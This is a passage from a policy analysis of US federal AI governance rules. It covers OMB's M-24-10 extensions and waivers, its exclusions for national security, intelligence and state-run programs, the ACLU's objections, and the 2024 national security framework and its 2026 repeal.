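In 2024, agencies relied heavily on extensions. The federal CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024) counted 227 rights-impacting or safety-impacting uses as of 16 December, 206 of which (91 percent) had received extensions. It gives no totals for waivers or determinations. OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) put the number of such uses at 351 by 23 January 2025, but the 206 extensions come from the December count.

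The CIO Council's *AI in Action* says OMB granted extensions "in select cases", which is hard to reconcile with the 91 percent figure. It also reports that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80 percent of these uses and independent evaluations for more than 70 percent. Many of the systems with extensions must therefore have already met some of the practices. When deciding on requests, OMB considered the agency's reasons, its plans for reducing risk and whether switching the system off would interrupt critical services.

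The extensions would have run out by 1 December 2025. But M-25-21 replaced the old deadline with 3 April 2026, which gave these systems about four more months.

That was also the date by which agencies had to publish summaries of their waivers under the new rules. When FedScoop checked the inventories that month, most did not mention waivers, and a few listed waivers as an option but had not used one. The Energy Department was one of the few agencies with a waiver in effect, having waived independent review for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. The department had classified the tool as not high-impact, so the waiver was not needed.

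Reclassification was more common in FedScoop's account. The Energy Department removed the high-impact label from two Microsoft Copilot uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same for a records management system. Veterans Affairs moved four high-impact uses from deployment to an earlier stage or to retirement, which exempted them from the requirements. Some of these changes were probably right, since a general office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision about someone's rights.

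The low number of waivers is therefore weak evidence that agencies were following the practices. The count also leaves out Homeland Security and Justice, the departments the ACLU worried about most, because they had not posted updated inventories at the time of FedScoop's report. Homeland Security was using a high-impact app called Mobile Fortify, which agents use to photograph people and check their identity against a database. Without the updated inventory, the public could not tell whether the department had met the practices for the app, waived any of them or missed the deadline.

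## National security systems, intelligence agencies and state programs left out

Most or all of M-24-10 did not apply to national security systems, intelligence agencies and state programs that run on federal money, so no one needed a waiver to skip its minimum practices there. Agencies that did need a waiver had to give a reason and report it to OMB. The ACLU asked OMB to narrow each of these gaps, but OMB declined, mostly on legal grounds.

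### Three separate exclusions

Young's final text limits the memorandum's reach over national security in three ways:

- **National security systems.** The memorandum does not cover AI that works as a component of one, whichever agency operates it. Federal law (44 U.S.C. 3552) defines these systems mainly by function. A system qualifies if its use involves intelligence activities, codes and ciphers for national security, military command or weapons, or if it is critical to a military or intelligence mission. It also qualifies if rules for classified information protect it at all times.
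- **The Intelligence Community.** Its members are exempt from the inventories and the minimum practices, even for AI outside national security systems. OMB encouraged them to follow the practices anyway. They still had to name Chief AI Officers and publish compliance plans, since neither requirement has an intelligence exception.
- **The Defense Department.** It does not have to list its uses of AI one by one, but it must follow the minimum practices for AI outside national security systems. Its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, have the wider exemption.

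Suppose four offices bought the same software for rating people as security risks, and it met the definition of rights-impacting AI. Their duties would have differed:

| Where the software runs | Inventory | Minimum practices |
|---|---|---|
| FBI criminal investigators, ordinary network | Individual entry, unless the information is too sensitive | Required |
| FBI intelligence arm, ordinary network | Exempt | Encouraged |
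| Army office outside intelligence, ordinary network | Aggregate figures only | Required |
| Any agency, inside a national security system | Not covered | Not covered |

Some commenters asked OMB to state explicitly that the memorandum covers "dual-use" systems, which serve both national security and other purposes. OMB did not do so. Because the exclusion depends on how an agency is using the AI, the memorandum should still have covered a dual-use model when it was used for other purposes.

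### The ACLU's policy argument

The ACLU told OMB that intelligence agencies and the military had raced to bring AI into decisions about whom to surveil, put on watchlists, label a national security risk or target with lethal weapons. It cited the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created. The ACLU added that the public knew almost nothing about these systems. This secrecy makes the claim hard to verify, but it also supports the ACLU's point about the lack of accountability.

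The ACLU also argued that existing rules were too weak. OMB had written in the draft that other policies govern national security AI, which the ACLU called "a significant overstatement". The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the intelligence agencies, had published six high-level principles, including a commitment to be transparent and accountable, but the ACLU had seen little evidence of transparency or accountability. The Defense Department had released a toolkit for responsible AI in November 2023, but its staff did not have to use it.

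OMB kept its claim in the final text. The policies it listed included Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which sets binding rules on autonomy in weapon systems. The ACLU's description therefore does not fit every policy on the list, but the directive does not help people whom AI places on a watchlist.

Executive Order 14110 also called for a separate National Security Memorandum on AI. The ACLU objected that the order described this future document in less detail than OMB's draft, and that nothing guaranteed meaningful protections. OMB replied that the order required the document to include "specific AI assurance and risk-management practices". This partly answered the objection, but agencies would have no such practices until the president issued the memorandum, and a later president could withdraw it.

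The ACLU concluded that OMB should cover these agencies wherever possible. It would have allowed changes to the requirements only for specific uses, where national security strictly justified them and overseers inside and outside the agency could check. It asked OMB to:

- extend the memorandum to national security systems that affect people in the United States
- make intelligence agencies keep inventories, subject to strict declassification review
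- hold intelligence agencies to the minimum practices
- presume that AI affects rights when it informs national security decisions about surveillance, watchlists, border and immigration searches, or risk assessments

In its *Comments Submitted to the Office of Management and Budget on Draft Guidance*, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, also asked OMB to remove the wholesale exemptions.

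Secrecy, the best argument against the ACLU's position, is a good reason to drop or delay notice in some cases, but not to drop testing in all of them. Telling a suspected spy that AI had flagged him, or letting him opt out, could ruin the investigation. But most of the minimum practices take place inside the agency. An intelligence service can assess a system's risks, test it and have another office review the results without telling outsiders anything. The ACLU's case-by-case approach allows for this difference, unlike OMB's blanket exclusions.

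### The dispute over OMB's authority

The ACLU argued that OMB had the legal authority to at least apply the minimum practices to intelligence and defense agencies' AI outside national security systems. It did not claim that OMB could make all the changes the ACLU wanted on its own.

Section 10.1(i) of Executive Order 14110 barred OMB from applying its guidance to AI that served as "a component of a national security system". The ACLU pointed out that this excludes systems rather than whole agencies. The exclusion might not cover an intelligence agency's software for screening job applicants, for example.

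The ACLU also cited the Advancing American AI Act, one of the two statutes behind M-24-10. The Act exempts the Defense Department only from the inventories, and OMB had already accepted that the minimum practices applied to the department. The Act's exception for intelligence agencies is broader, but the ACLU argued that nothing in the Act "expressly exempts" them from the minimum practices.

That last step is weak because the ACLU acknowledged that the Act generally excludes intelligence agencies. Congress also had no reason to mention the minimum practices in 2022, since OMB did not propose them until 2023. OMB replied that none of the Act's requirements or authorities apply to the Intelligence Community. If so, OMB could not have used the Act to impose the practices on intelligence agencies.

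But OMB had also claimed authority under the AI in Government Act of 2020 and its older power over federal information policy. It did not explain why these could not support minimum practices for intelligence agencies. According to a footnote in M-24-10, the 2020 Act defines "agency" to include any establishment in the executive branch, with a few exceptions that do not mention intelligence. OMB also seems to have thought the 2020 Act reached intelligence agencies, because it required "each agency" to publish a compliance plan under that Act but made an exception for the Intelligence Community in the next paragraph, on inventories.

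OMB could have given two better answers. The first is that the 2020 Act directs it to issue a memorandum but does not clearly let it make risk practices binding. The duty to stop using AI might then depend on the 2022 Act's clause about "any other issue or concern", which does not cover intelligence agencies. This would explain why OMB encouraged those agencies to follow the practices but did not require them to. The second is that OMB works for the president and could exclude intelligence agencies as a matter of policy, even if the law allowed it to include them. OMB's actual reply shows that it could not rely on the 2022 Act, but not that the law prevented it from covering intelligence agencies.

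Even if the ACLU had won this point, the effect would have been limited, because much of the AI that intelligence agencies use for surveillance or targeting is probably part of a national security system, which the executive order already excluded. The change would mainly have affected support functions such as hiring. The ACLU recognized that OMB might lack the power to do more, and urged the president and Congress to revisit the limits.

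### The 2024 framework and its repeal

On 24 October 2024, President Biden issued the promised document, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25). It set the overall policy, and a companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, set detailed rules for agencies.

The framework covered AI only when it was a component of a national security system, and left all other federal AI to M-24-10. This left open the gap that the ACLU had identified in its legal argument, because an intelligence agency's AI on an ordinary network fell under M-24-10, which exempted the agency from the minimum practices.

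The framework banned nine uses of AI in national security systems. Some bans were substantial, and agencies could not let AI make the final decision on a person's immigration classification or remove human involvement from actions critical to a presidential decision to use nuclear weapons. Others added little to existing law, such as the bans on "unlawfully" suppressing free speech and "unlawfully" disadvantaging people because of their race or religion.

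High-impact uses were legal but had to meet a set of minimum practices. The framework presumed that AI was high-impact if it significantly influenced certain activities:

- classifying a person as a suspected terrorist, insider threat or other national security threat, where this could affect the person's liberty, job, immigration status or rights
- tracking or identifying people in real time by biometrics alone, for military or law enforcement action
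- determining a person's immigration classification or entry into the United States
- any activity on M-24-10's lists, if it took place in the United States, affected US persons or bore on immigration

The list came fairly close to the additions the ACLU had wanted, especially on watchlists and risk assessments.

Agencies had 180 days, until late April 2025, to begin following the practices. They had to assess each system's risks, test it in a realistic context, look for unlawful discrimination, train its operators and monitor it. They needed an independent evaluation only "to the extent practicable".

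The framework did not require agencies to notify members of the public whom a system harmed, such as travelers on a watchlist, or to offer them an appeal. But agencies were supposed to tell federal employees and service members when AI informed an adverse employment decision, such as denying a promotion, and, where practicable, to let them ask a person to reconsider it.

The framework's waivers were stricter than M-24-10's in that they lasted at most a year, the kind of limit the ACLU had sought, though Chief AI Officers could renew them. The officers also had to report each waiver to the president's national security adviser within three days. But they could grant waivers on an additional ground, "exceptionally grave damage to national security". Agencies sent their yearly inventories of high-impact uses to the adviser instead of publishing them. The public was to receive the total number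 of waivers, lists of any categories that agencies added, and oversight reports with the classified parts removed.

The Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* quotes an ACLU press release objecting that the national security policy "imposes few substantive safeguards" and largely lets agencies decide how to reduce the risks. Patrick Toomey, deputy director of the ACLU's National Security Project, criticized the lack of transparency and independent oversight. The trade publication SecurityWeek reported that the ACLU also complained that agencies would "police themselves".

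The criticism of oversight was fair, since the framework relied on officials within the executive branch, most of them in the agency that was using the AI. The claim that it had few safeguards was too harsh, because its rules on assessment and testing closely resembled those in M-24-10, which the ACLU had praised. But without notice or a public inventory, outsiders could hardly tell whether agencies were following the rules.

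The Trump administration repealed these rules on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which almost certainly includes the framework that NSM-25 had called for. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the White House called NSM-25 outdated and said it had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates".

NSPM-11 gave OMB's director and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue a new policy on AI in national security systems. The policy was supposed to be as consistent as possible with rules such as M-25-21, "to the extent appropriate". A policy that followed M-25-21 closely would require impact assessments and testing, and might offer appeals. But the White House let the director and the committee decide what was appropriate, and did not require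 them to publish the policy.

NSPM-11 offers people little specific protection. It requires testing, but mainly to make systems secure and reliable. It bars "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but this ban does not restrict surveillance that is already legal. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), argued that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law.

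The new arrangement also weakens OMB's 2024 explanation as a reason to keep the exclusion. OMB had called it "inappropriate" to include national security systems because of section 10.1(i) of Executive Order 14110, so the main obstacle was a presidential decision that another president could change. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but M-25-21 still left these systems out. In 2026, the president told OMB's director to help write rules for them.

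### Which systems count as national security systems

If OMB could not regulate national security systems, the ACLU wanted every agency to identify which of its AI systems it placed in that category and explain why. It feared that agencies would misuse the label to shield AI for ordinary law enforcement and immigration work. Other commenters worried that a system with only a trivial national security purpose might qualify.

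OMB replied that "national security system" is not a designation "for an agency to make lightly". Federal law limits the grounds for it, and two presidential directives, National Security Directive 42 and National Security Memorandum 8, imposed strict cybersecurity controls on any system that qualified. Those controls are burdensome, which probably deters some abuse of the label. But the ACLU had asked for a way to check whether agencies applied the legal definition correctly, and OMB did not offer one. Such checks would be useful because parts of the definition are broad. For instance, an immigration agency might argue that a tool for screening travelers "involves intelligence activities" because it also looks for terrorists.

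The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), a cybersecurity directive that Trump signed on 12 June, meets a small part of the request. It requires each agency to keep an inventory of its national security systems, update it every year and make it available to the director of the NSA. It also creates a working group to resolve conflicts over which systems in civilian agencies count as national security systems. That could help with the problem the ACLU described, since civilian agencies do much of the government's law enforcement and immigration work.

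However, the purpose of the inventory is to protect systems from attack. Agencies must report at least how many information systems they have and how many of those are national security systems. They do not have to record which ones use AI, justify the national security label or publish anything. The working group might question a doubtful label, but it has no instruction to look for AI that affects people's rights.

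NSPM-12 also rescinds the two directives that OMB had cited as safeguards. It replaces them with its own cybersecurity requirements, so labeling a system a "national security system" still brings extra requirements. The definition of such systems in federal law remains.

### State and local programs

M-24-10 covered AI that contractors ran for federal agencies, but not AI that state and local governments ran with federal money. A federal department that hired a company to run a child welfare scoring tool would have had to follow the minimum practices, but a county using the same tool in a program that received federal grants would not.

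Allegheny County's score for families was one of the ACLU's main examples. In 2023, the ACLU and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a nonprofit, published an audit of the tool. They identified two ways in which its design could produce bias:

- **The data.** The tool used county records on child welfare, juvenile probation and behavioral health. These records contain more about families who have had more contact with government agencies, which does not mean that their children are in more danger.
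- **The prediction.** The tool based its predictions on the county's past decisions to remove children. If the county had removed children from some groups too readily, the tool could learn to treat characteristics of those groups as signs of risk.

The ACLU warned that the tool could disproportionately flag Black families and families with disabilities for investigation. It described this to OMB as a risk in the tool's design and gave no figures on how many families the county had wrongly investigated. M-24-10's tests for proxies and disparities address this kind of risk, but the county did not have to run them, even though it and its human services department received federal funds.

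Besides Idaho's Medicaid spreadsheet, the ACLU cited local housing authorities that had used federal crime-fighting grants to buy surveillance systems. In Scott County, Virginia, cameras with facial recognition scanned passersby for people barred from public housing. The ACLU also noted that Justice Department grants and pandemic relief funds had helped local police pay for AI surveillance.

Leaving out state programs also makes M-24-10's list of uses presumed to affect rights look more protective than it was. The ACLU noted that state and local bodies carry out many of the listed uses. They make most decisions about school discipline, tenant screening and child welfare, so a rule on federal agencies' own AI reaches only a small share of those decisions.

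To extend the rules, the ACLU suggested that Chief AI Officers survey how states and localities used AI in federally funded programs, issue guidance and review whether their agencies had the power to regulate that use. It also suggested that OMB name programs that should follow the memorandum. As a precedent, the ACLU cited a provision of Executive Order 14110 that required the health secretary to publish a plan on states' use of automated systems in public benefits.

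OMB answered that federal financial assistance was outside the memorandum's scope because the two statutes and the executive order focus on agencies' own use of AI. This is a strong argument against binding states directly, but a less convincing reason to reject a survey, which would have placed duties only on federal officials.

OMB made a small concession in the final text by encouraging agencies to consider the minimum practices when choosing criteria for federal grants, as far as the law allowed. A department that funded child welfare programs could therefore have favored counties that tested their tools for racial disparities, but M-24-10 did not require this.
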